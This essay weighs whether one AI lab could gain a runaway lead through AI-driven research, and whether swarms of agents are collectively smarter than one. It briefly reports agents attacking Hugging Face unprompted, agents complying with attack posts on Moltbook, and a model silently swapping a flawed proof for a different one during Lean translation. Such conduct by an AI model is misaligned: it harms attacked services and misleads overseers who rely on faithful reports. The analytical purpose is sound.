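| Does AI need a few big insights or many small ones? | Many small ones | A few big ones | Unclear |

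Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc, which today's best systems don't use. Brain emulation still looks distant, although in 2008 he and Hanson were both very unsure when it or other machine intelligence would arrive.

Hanson did better on the two questions that matter most for a single project's lead. He expected AI designs to converge, as designs for cars and steam engines had, and nearly all leading systems now use some version of the Transformer. An improvement to it by any project can help with text, images and speech. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that two separately trained models still can't simply swap what they have learned. Averaging two networks, for example, generally works only if they began as the same network and shared their early training. That is a fair defence of what Yudkowsky said about AIs exchanging thoughts, but a rival can catch up by copying the leader's methods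 or training on the answers of the leader's model, without merging the two models.

In 2008, Yudkowsky estimated that a mind about as clever as a person's could probably run on a desktop computer of the day, and perhaps on one from 1996. Progress since 2012 has instead depended on ever larger amounts of hardware. In Yudkowsky's defence, researchers in 2008 might have done a lot with their computers if they had had today's algorithms, but people found those algorithms while they had access to much better hardware. Yudkowsky could still be proved right if someone discovers the efficient algorithm that Byrnes expects.

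The evidence on human knowledge is mixed. AlphaGo Zero learned superhuman Go in 2017 without studying any human games, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Language models, however, learn from a large share of everything people have written. Since 2023, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, which supports Yudkowsky's view a little. The last question is hard to score because a simple design can still take thousands of small improvements to work well.

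The way AI companies now compete fits Hanson's 2008 view better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2021 that AI had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued it would in the debate. But none of these predictions tests what happens when AI does most of the research, which was their main disagreement.

### How long leads have lasted

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, according to Epoch AI. Seventeen other models then took first place between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks.

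These figures make the race look closer than it was, because they count a new leader each time a company overtakes its own model. In a later table from Epoch AI, first place passed between companies only nine times over the same period, and only among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI led for about 80% of that time, including three spells of six to seven months. Some of the leads were also too small to mean much. For example, Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score.

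OpenAI kept returning to first place because it released new models often, but its rivals were never far behind. Google took about three and a half months to pass OpenAI's o1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about as long to pass GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic passed GPT-5.5 Pro with Claude Fable 5 in seven weeks. In September 2026, a different index, compiled by Artificial Analysis (2026), ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third.

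Open-weight models have been close behind too. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the lag had grown slightly, from three months in their organisation's October 2025 analysis. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a four-month lag can mean a substantial difference in ability. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

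Progress has already sped up once without giving one company a lasting lead. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored higher than either but lower than the full o1, which OpenAI had released in the meantime. This is a good example of the leaks Hanson expected. Rivals could copy the method behind this speed-up, but they might find it harder to copy one that came from using a better private model for research.

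### Few competitors, and what they keep private

The cost of computing keeps most organisations out of the race. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the computing used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If a project used the same amount for three years while others kept up with this trend, it would end up with between 1/64 and 1/125 as much computing as they had. A small project therefore has little chance of competing, at least with current methods.

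Several companies can still afford to compete, and followers may be able to spend less than the leader. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A rival that learned which experiments had worked could skip many of the failures. One project would be left without competitors only if its rivals ran out of money or chips, or if a government shut them down or merged them.

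Public rankings also miss models that companies use internally. If every company used its best model for three months before releasing it, the order and timing of releases would still show who was ahead. But if the leader waited nine months while the others waited three, its real lead would be six months longer than it appeared. OpenAI's secret research model and the restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview show that companies have models their competitors can't freely use, but not that any company has gained six months this way.

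### A feedback loop in numbers

Suppose AI does all of a company's research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Some will duplicate one another's work, so suppose they get only 60% more done in total. The company has already found the easiest improvements, so the next doubling of efficiency takes more work than the first. If the first doubling took 12 months, the second will be faster only if it takes less than 60% more work.

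| Extra work needed for each new doubling | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Time to become 16 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months | 5 months | 2.7 years |
| 60% | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 4 years |
| 100% | 12 months | 15 months | 19 months | 23 months | 5.8 years |

Growth speeds up in the first row because research effort rises faster than difficulty. In the last row, difficulty rises faster than effort, so progress slows even though AI is doing all the research. Automating research is not enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

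Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the usual equation for this kind of loop:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the AI's ability or efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it is improving, and k sets the initial pace. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is greater than 1, the same time if r is 1, and more time if r is less than 1. The three rows of the table correspond to r of about 1.4, 1 and 0.7.

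Taken literally, the equation for the first row has efficiency reaching infinity after four years. Ord argues that this is much harder than such equations suggest, because a company has to design, train and test each new system before that system can help build the next. He calls the time this takes the "generation time". Unless it shrinks towards zero fast enough, only a limited number of improvements can happen in any period, so ability stays finite however much each improvement adds.

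But even with a minimum generation time, growth could still be fast enough for one project to get far ahead. Ord describes an early model in which each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last. If no doubling could take less than three months, speed would never become infinite, but it would eventually increase sixteenfold every year.

Growth can also start quickly and then run into a different limit, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If AI can improve only the methods that account for half the cost of training, even making those methods free would only halve the total cost. Likewise, software that already gets half the possible speed from a chip can at most become twice as fast. A company might mistake such a spurt for the start of an explosion and expect a much larger lead than it will get.

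### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI would have to help research for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. If so, each tripling of efficiency has to triple research effort, or progress will slow. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score on the Epoch index, so 7 more points would have to make research roughly three times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

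They think the actual gain has been around 9% per point. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The company's best widely available model had gained 16 points since February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped programmers at all, and 9% per point compounds to about four times over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues consider the engineers' self-reported figure very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported a gain of between 1.4 and 2 times. A twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point.

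The rate could have risen recently without showing in these averages. If the first 8 points brought no benefit and the last 8 brought the whole fourfold gain, the recent rate was 19% per point, which is above the threshold. With a twofold gain, it would be about 9% even on that assumption. The result depends mostly on how much people trust engineers' estimates of their own productivity. Even accurate estimates would probably overstate the effect on research, because engineers who write code four times faster may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

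Much of the evidence that the loop is strengthening also comes from the companies. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than its human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. It also said its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although more code doesn't always mean more progress. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less.

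Epoch AI provides a more independent measure. It looked for days on which a contributor to the code of OpenAI's Codex merged work that required very high effort. Such days rose from about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. This suggests that AI is helping programmers, but programming is only part of AI research, and people still supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

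A self-sustaining acceleration should also show up in the capabilities of new models. The best score in the Epoch AI table has risen in roughly a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, so there is no clear sign of acceleration yet. Naam found that agents' reliability on real work at OpenAI was improving more slowly than METR's trend suggests. But new models reflect research done months earlier, so a change in the summer of 2026 might not be visible until 2027.

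Progress might also accelerate in only some fields. Cunningham and colleagues think the near-term loop is more likely to improve skills that computers can check, such as coding and mathematics, than broader ones. One company could then be far ahead in software without having a human-like AI. It would still need chips and electricity, and local opposition could delay its data centres. The group cites a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled after such opposition in the first three months of 2026.

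Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different events. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. Both forecasts could be right, because each successor might improve on the last by less.

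### What four months would be worth

At the recent rate of 14 points a year, a four-month lead is worth about 4.7 points on the Epoch index.

| Pace of progress | Points gained in four months | A comparable gap between OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Recent rate | 4.7 | GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Pro, released four months later |
| Twice as fast | 9.3 | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months later |
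| Four times as fast | 18.7 | o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro, released 16 months later |

Suppose one company is four months ahead and its model becomes good enough to quadruple the pace of its research. Its rival is still progressing at the old rate, so over the next four months the leader's advantage grows from 4.7 points to 18.7. The rival's model then becomes good enough to do the same, and the gap stops growing. The leader is still four months ahead, but four months of progress now amounts to four times as many points.

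If the rival never speeds up, perhaps because it lacks chips, the gap keeps growing. After a year it would be about 47 points, or more than three years of progress at the old rate. That would be much closer to the single-project scenario. Ord warns that AI-driven research could produce a winner-take-all race by widening the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. In these examples, most of the danger comes from a lasting difference in pace. If both companies get the speed-up, four months apart, the first gains a large but stable lead.

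Even an 18.7-point lead might not let a company outgrow the rest of the world. That would be like having GPT-5.5 Pro while everyone else had o1, which would matter enormously in software and cybersecurity but less in manufacturing or medicine. Its rivals would also have four months to copy its methods, hire its staff or ask governments to intervene.

Over the next five years, a small group of leading companies therefore seems more likely than one project far ahead of the rest. But the chance of a single leader is too large to ignore, because the strength of the feedback loop is uncertain and companies could hide a change in its strength for months.

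### What would settle the question

AI companies could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing figures they already have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how quickly software efficiency is improving inside the companies, how companies divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. There is no public data on how much of a company's research budget is spent on running AI systems as researchers. They also suggest a randomised trial to measure how much more research people complete with a better model.

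A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would barely help, millions of AI researchers wouldn't help much either until their company had more chips.

These figures would show whether progress can accelerate, but measuring a lead also requires knowing when companies first use their models internally. Each company could give an outside auditor dated test results for its best internal model, and the auditor could publish the gaps between companies without naming them. If the second-best company's lag behind the leader grew from four months to eight and then to twelve, one project would be pulling away. If progress became twice as fast while the lag stayed at four months, the rivals would be speeding up too.

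## Do many agents together become more intelligent than one?

A million copies of an AI researcher working in one company are not necessarily more intelligent together than a single copy. In experiments so far, extra agents have mostly made work faster and sometimes more reliable. A few results suggest that a group can also solve problems that its members could not solve alone, but most tests give the group more time and computing power than the single agent.

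### Speed, reliability and reach

Many agents can work faster than one. Ten agents that each search one archive may finish in a day what would take a single agent ten days. They can also be more reliable, because agents that do the same calculation and compare answers catch some of one another's mistakes. But collective intelligence requires the group to solve a problem that no member could solve alone, however long it worked.

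A team of agents may beat a single agent on a timed test because it is faster, rather than because it can solve problems the single agent can't. In a two-hour test, the team may solve a problem that one agent would have solved in twenty hours. A team that makes more attempts also has more chances to succeed by luck. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of finding at least one, but a single agent could make the same attempts one after another.

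The reliability of a majority vote depends on how independent the voters' mistakes are. Suppose three voters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such voters, the majority would be right about 92% of the time. If the voters are identical copies that always give the same answer, the majority is right 70% of the time no matter how many copies vote.

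Copies of a language model usually fall between these extremes. They choose their words partly at random, so they make different mistakes, but they all lack whatever the base model failed to learn. Suppose every copy gets the same 20% of questions wrong, and each is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. One copy is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote among three copies is right about 77% of the time, but adding more copies can't raise that above 80%. After the first few voters, adding members with different blind spots helps more than adding copies.

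### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, reports the most striking gain in reliability. Its system, MAKER, solved a 20-disk version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone had made errors within a few hundred.

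MAKER gave every move to new agents running on a small OpenAI model. Each agent received the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. Agents kept voting on a move until one answer was three votes ahead. The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or too long, because these often came from confused reasoning. It completed the puzzle without an error.

If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with this probability:

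1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

An agent that is right 99.8% of the time would make its first error after about 500 moves on average. If agents vote on each move and the winning move needs a three-vote lead, the chance of a wrong move falls to about eight in a billion, and the chance of finishing the whole puzzle without a mistake is about 99%. This calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent. If the model consistently misread one position, the wrong move would win the vote.

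In a literal sense, the group did something that none of its members could do. But the researchers supplied the strategy, and a few lines of code can solve the same puzzle. No agent had to find a plan or notice that one had failed. One copy of the model could also have cast all the votes in turn, so MAKER is better evidence for the value of careful checking than for collective intelligence.

### When teams get in their own way

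*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues, is a broader test. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team, in 180 combinations of team, model and task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team the agents never communicated, in another a coordinator directed them, in a third they discussed the work as equals, and in the fourth they had a coordinator and also talked to each other. All the systems had the same tools and similar token budgets, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons.

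Teams did best when the work divided easily. On financial analysis, where agents can examine revenue, costs and market news separately, a team with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Each step in that task changes which materials are available for the next, so agents that share the planning have to keep telling one another what has changed. Their messages also take up tokens that a single agent could use for thinking.

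Teams of agents brought little benefit, or made results worse, once a single agent scored about 45% on a task. Models will pass that mark on more tasks as they improve, so if the pattern holds, teams that are useful now may only slow down later models.

The Towers of Hanoi is also sequential, yet MAKER's agents succeeded. They had a complete strategy and an exact record of where the disks were, so they never needed to agree on a plan. Dividing a sequential task seems to work only when each agent can do its step without understanding the whole task.

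These results may already be partly out of date, because developers now train models to work in teams. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, has said that the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Earlier reasoning models were trained to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

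Newer tests give mixed evidence on whether teams gain reach. Understanding AI reports that, in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, most of the improvement came with the increase from one agent to ten. A hundred agents did much better than ten or thirty in the first two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time, so the gain was in speed. But in a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, teams beat single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had ample time and resources. One of the tasks was only ever finished by a team. This is the best evidence of reach so far, but it comes from a few examples.

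### Debate inside one model

Evans and colleagues base their view of a reasoning model as a society on *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), an earlier study by Junsol Kim and colleagues. The two groups share two members. The study found more questions, changes of perspective and disagreements in the written reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B than in the output of ordinary chat models.

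The study also tested whether this style of reasoning improves answers. In one experiment, the researchers strengthened an internal feature of a model that is associated with surprise in conversation, as when someone says "Oh!" The model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle roughly doubled. In another, models rewarded only for correct answers began to question and correct themselves more.

This is good evidence that arguing with itself helps a model reason. It is much weaker evidence that advanced AI must be plural in a way that is incompatible with the boxed-mind picture, because all the voices come from one trained network, work through one text and belong to one company. A person who argues with themselves while planning a journey is still one person.

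The finding may count against large networks of separate agents. If one model can criticize its own reasoning, a separate critic running on the same base model may add little. A critic with different training could still catch errors that all of the first model's internal perspectives miss.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, a swarm produced a more impressive result than any benchmark score. OpenAI announced that its agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water flow, can break down. In their solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. Whether this can happen is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

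OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents in one group worked at the same time, using an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and reached their answer about 88 hours after the effort began. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

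Using many agents may have made the work far faster. If 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours without duplicating anything, one agent at the same pace would have needed about 100 years. It would also have had to rely on its own notes from that time, because no agent could have held 130 billion tokens in its context window.

But OpenAI never tested whether it needed so many agents. Brown said that 1,000 might have done nearly as well and that he had no evidence 10,000 were necessary. He gave most of the credit to the model and wouldn't "even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent" work. The percentage is hard to interpret, since the model and the large number of agents could both have been necessary, but his opinion carries weight because he works on multi-agent AI and would have reason to praise it.

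OpenAI's staff also helped the swarm. They first assigned separate groups of agents to different versions of the problem. After nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They later used Codex to collect each group's best insights and pass them on, and switched the agents to a better version of the model during the run. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. Some of the collective's intelligence and organisation therefore came from people.

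Much smaller groups have also done important mathematics. In August, an unreleased version of Claude coordinated about sixty subagents to improve a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain points of a function all lie on one line. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that mathematicians had previously proved this for about 42% of the points, and that Claude raised the figure to more than 66%. Claude wrote about 31 million tokens, less than a thousandth of what the Navier–Stokes run used.

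In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis itself (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps. This looks more like one person working with one model than a swarm, although many copies of Claude may have been running. It also fits what Evans and colleagues call a "centaur", a combination of human and machine.

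### Has anyone verified the Navier–Stokes proof?

Computers have checked a proof of the result, but mathematicians have not confirmed the proof that OpenAI wrote out in words. GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Three days later, the Clay institute said the problem "has apparently been settled", but left its own evaluation for later.

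A check in Lean shows that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. People still have to confirm that this statement is the real problem and find out whether the code follows the written argument. In this case it doesn't, as *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows. For example, one written estimate requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. Another estimate has a different bound and proof in Lean.

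Bastounis and colleagues show why this matters with a simpler case. They gave Astra a true statement about a cubic polynomial, with a proof that factorised the polynomial wrongly, and asked for the same argument in Lean. Astra instead returned a correct proof, which passed the check. A reader who saw only that the Lean proof had passed might have trusted the faulty original.

They don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. So the theorem is probably true, and the AI systems probably proved it, but the 166-page written argument still needs ordinary review. The result covers only versions of the problem in which an outside force drives the fluid. In November, Alpöge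 and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a proof for a version without such a force. It depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*.

These doubts hardly affect the case for collective intelligence. Even a perfect proof could not show how much the 10,000 agents gained from working together, because OpenAI had no results from fewer agents to compare it with.

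### Naam's argument about diminishing returns

In October 2026, Naam argued that extra agents add much more speed than intelligence. He starts with a power law, in which output is proportional to the number of agents raised to some exponent. Doubling the number of agents doubles output if the exponent is 1, and less than doubles it if the exponent is lower.

| Exponent | Agents needed to double output | Output from 1,024 times as many agents |
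|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 1,024 times as much |
| 0.5 | 4 times as many | 32 times as much |
| 0.2 | 32 times as many | 4 times as much |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times as many | Twice as much |

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often assume high exponents. Naam cites an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, an exponent of almost 1.4. Under that assumption, 1,024 times as many researchers would make software improve about 14,000 times as fast.

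Naam thinks the best evidence on harder problems fits weaker returns than any row of the table shows. If returns are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same number of points to a score. A team that gained 5 points by going from one agent to ten would gain 20 points with 10,000 agents and 45 with a billion. In some of the results he reviews, the gains level off even sooner, as they do with voting when every copy has the same blind spots.

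Naam also points out that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. If the relationship is a power law, its exponent is about 0.1. But these figures are weak evidence about how well agents work together, because token use can rise for many reasons and a shortage of chips can limit experiments however many agents plan them.

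Ord is less pessimistic, putting the exponent for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol between 0.5 and 0.7, similar to economists' estimates for human teams. At 0.6, ten times as many agents would finish a job in about a quarter of the time but do about two and a half times as much work in total. His estimate is compatible with Naam's view because Ord is estimating how much sooner a group finishes, while Naam is mainly asking whether it can solve harder problems.

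Naam's case is persuasive about today's swarms but less so about those of 2031. He admits that he has less experimental data than he would like, and the exponent can change. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues more generally that forecasts need to consider how quickly people get better at using more research effort at once. A human firm of 10,000 would achieve little without managers, accounts and meetings, all of which had to be invented, and AI teams may need inventions of their own.

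### The case for a new scaling law

Some OpenAI researchers think that swarms are the start of a new scaling law, a regular way to turn more computing power into better results. The precedent is o1, which did much better when it used more tokens to think. A swarm divides the thinking among many agents, so it can use more computing power before a deadline and split up a problem too large for one context window.

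Many agents working together can also run more AI experiments in the same time. This doesn't make the agents themselves cleverer, but it may help them build a cleverer successor. Brown doesn't expect it to make AI research a hundred times faster soon, though he doesn't rule out a threefold speedup. The laboratory with the best group of agents might then build the best single model and extend its lead.

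Cheap agents can also produce work faster than people can check it. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave swarms of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field, told them to make useful progress, and had a fresh agent review every result. Within weeks, the swarms had produced so many notes, proofs and drafts that the two researchers expected to need months to review them. They found no major scientific error in what they had checked. Adding more agents would have produced more results, but not necessarily better science unless the reviewing agents also improved.

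The name "scaling law" still seems premature. A law should predict the effect of the next tenfold increase in agents, but nobody has published a curve that reaches 10,000 agents on hard problems, and the one famous result at that scale is a single data point.

### Institutions without much conversation

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, agents interact without a laboratory in charge. People cannot post there directly, but they can run agents that do. Evans and colleagues cite it as an "embryonic" glimpse of a future with billions of interacting minds.

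*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied nine days of activity by 27,269 agents, who wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. Within days the agents were discussing governance, trade and mutual aid, and had founded a religion, Crustafarianism, with five tenets and a lobster god.

The conversations had much less back-and-forth than the topics suggest. Almost 89% of comments replied to an original post rather than to another comment, and no exchange went more than four replies deep. Only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions. Nearly half of the communities became inactive within an hour of their creation. About 14% of the agents showed signs, such as near-identical names or repeated posts, of belonging to coordinated groups with a common owner.

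The evidence for institutions is weak as well, because Zhang and colleagues detected them by searching for keywords. If an agent writes "we need a constitution", that counts as governance even if nobody drafts one. Better evidence would be agents following a rule when they would have gained by breaking it, or making a trade that let both sides do something they couldn't do before. Based on these figures, most of Moltbook's institutions look like imitations of what people write online.

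Moltbook doesn't show that agents can't coordinate, because it gave them no common task. Activity also peaked during American and European working hours, which suggests that many agents acted only when their owners were awake. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had an objective, and they divided the work among themselves without being told to.

### From one laboratory's swarm to an open network

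OpenAI's swarm is weak evidence about the open networks in the patchwork hypothesis, because its agents shared a base model, a goal and an owner. They didn't have to charge for their work, protect a customer's secrets or consider whether another agent was lying. When some groups made better progress, staff could share their insights with the rest overnight, whereas independent firms would want a contract before sharing theirs.

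Agents trained to trust their teammates may do badly among strangers. On Moltbook, posts that Zhang and colleagues classed as attacks received scores about six times as high as normal posts. Only 7.5% of replies to the attacks gave a warning or reported them, while 4.9% complied. An open network could spread bad ideas as efficiently as good ones. Holme (2026) objects in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* that people who expect a collective superintelligence look at human groups' successes and forget those groups' collective stupidity.

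But an open network could have an advantage that OpenAI's swarm lacked, since models from different companies may have different blind spots. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a mathematical argument for specialists. In their idealised model, a single learner's error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/D), where N is the number of training examples and D the number of dimensions of the whole problem. If specialists divide the problem into parts with at most d dimensions each, their error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). If D is 20 and d is 5, a single learner needs about a million times as many examples to halve its error, while the specialists need only 32 times as many.

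The comparison favors the specialists by assuming that the tasks separate cleanly and that something sends each one to the right specialist almost without error, while the single learner has to cover the whole space without using its structure. Real networks learn a good deal of structure, and some large models already send different inputs to different parts of the network. The argument also applies to specialists trained separately, so it gives no reason to expect much from 10,000 copies of one model.

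OpenAI's result therefore probably overstates how well agents in an open network would cooperate, and may understate what they could gain from variety. It is much stronger evidence that one project can own a very capable collective than that general ability will arise in a market.

### A fair test at equal computing power

An experiment could separate speed, reliability and reach if every group had the same tools and the same total amount of computing, including the computing used for messages. The problems should be new and hard, with answers that a computer can check. They should include some that divide easily and some that need one long chain of reasoning.

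A test could compare one hundred agents working together for ten hours with a single copy of the same model working for a thousand hours, or about six weeks. Another hundred copies could work for ten hours without communicating and submit whichever answer passed the check. A mixed team of models from several companies could work with the same budget.

If the single agent eventually solved everything the team did, the team would have gained only speed. If the separate copies did as well as the team, the benefit would have come from making many attempts rather than from cooperation. The "one mind" claim would look doubtful if the team regularly solved problems that neither the single agent nor the separate copies could. If only the mixed team did this, the result would favour networks of different models over one laboratory's swarm.

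Repeating the test with ten, a hundred and a thousand agents would also show whether Naam's curves hold for models trained to cooperate. The single agent might still fail because it lost track of its notes in the fourth week, which would be more a sign of poor memory than evidence that agents do better in groups. The researchers would have to repeat the test whenever developers fixed that kind of fault.
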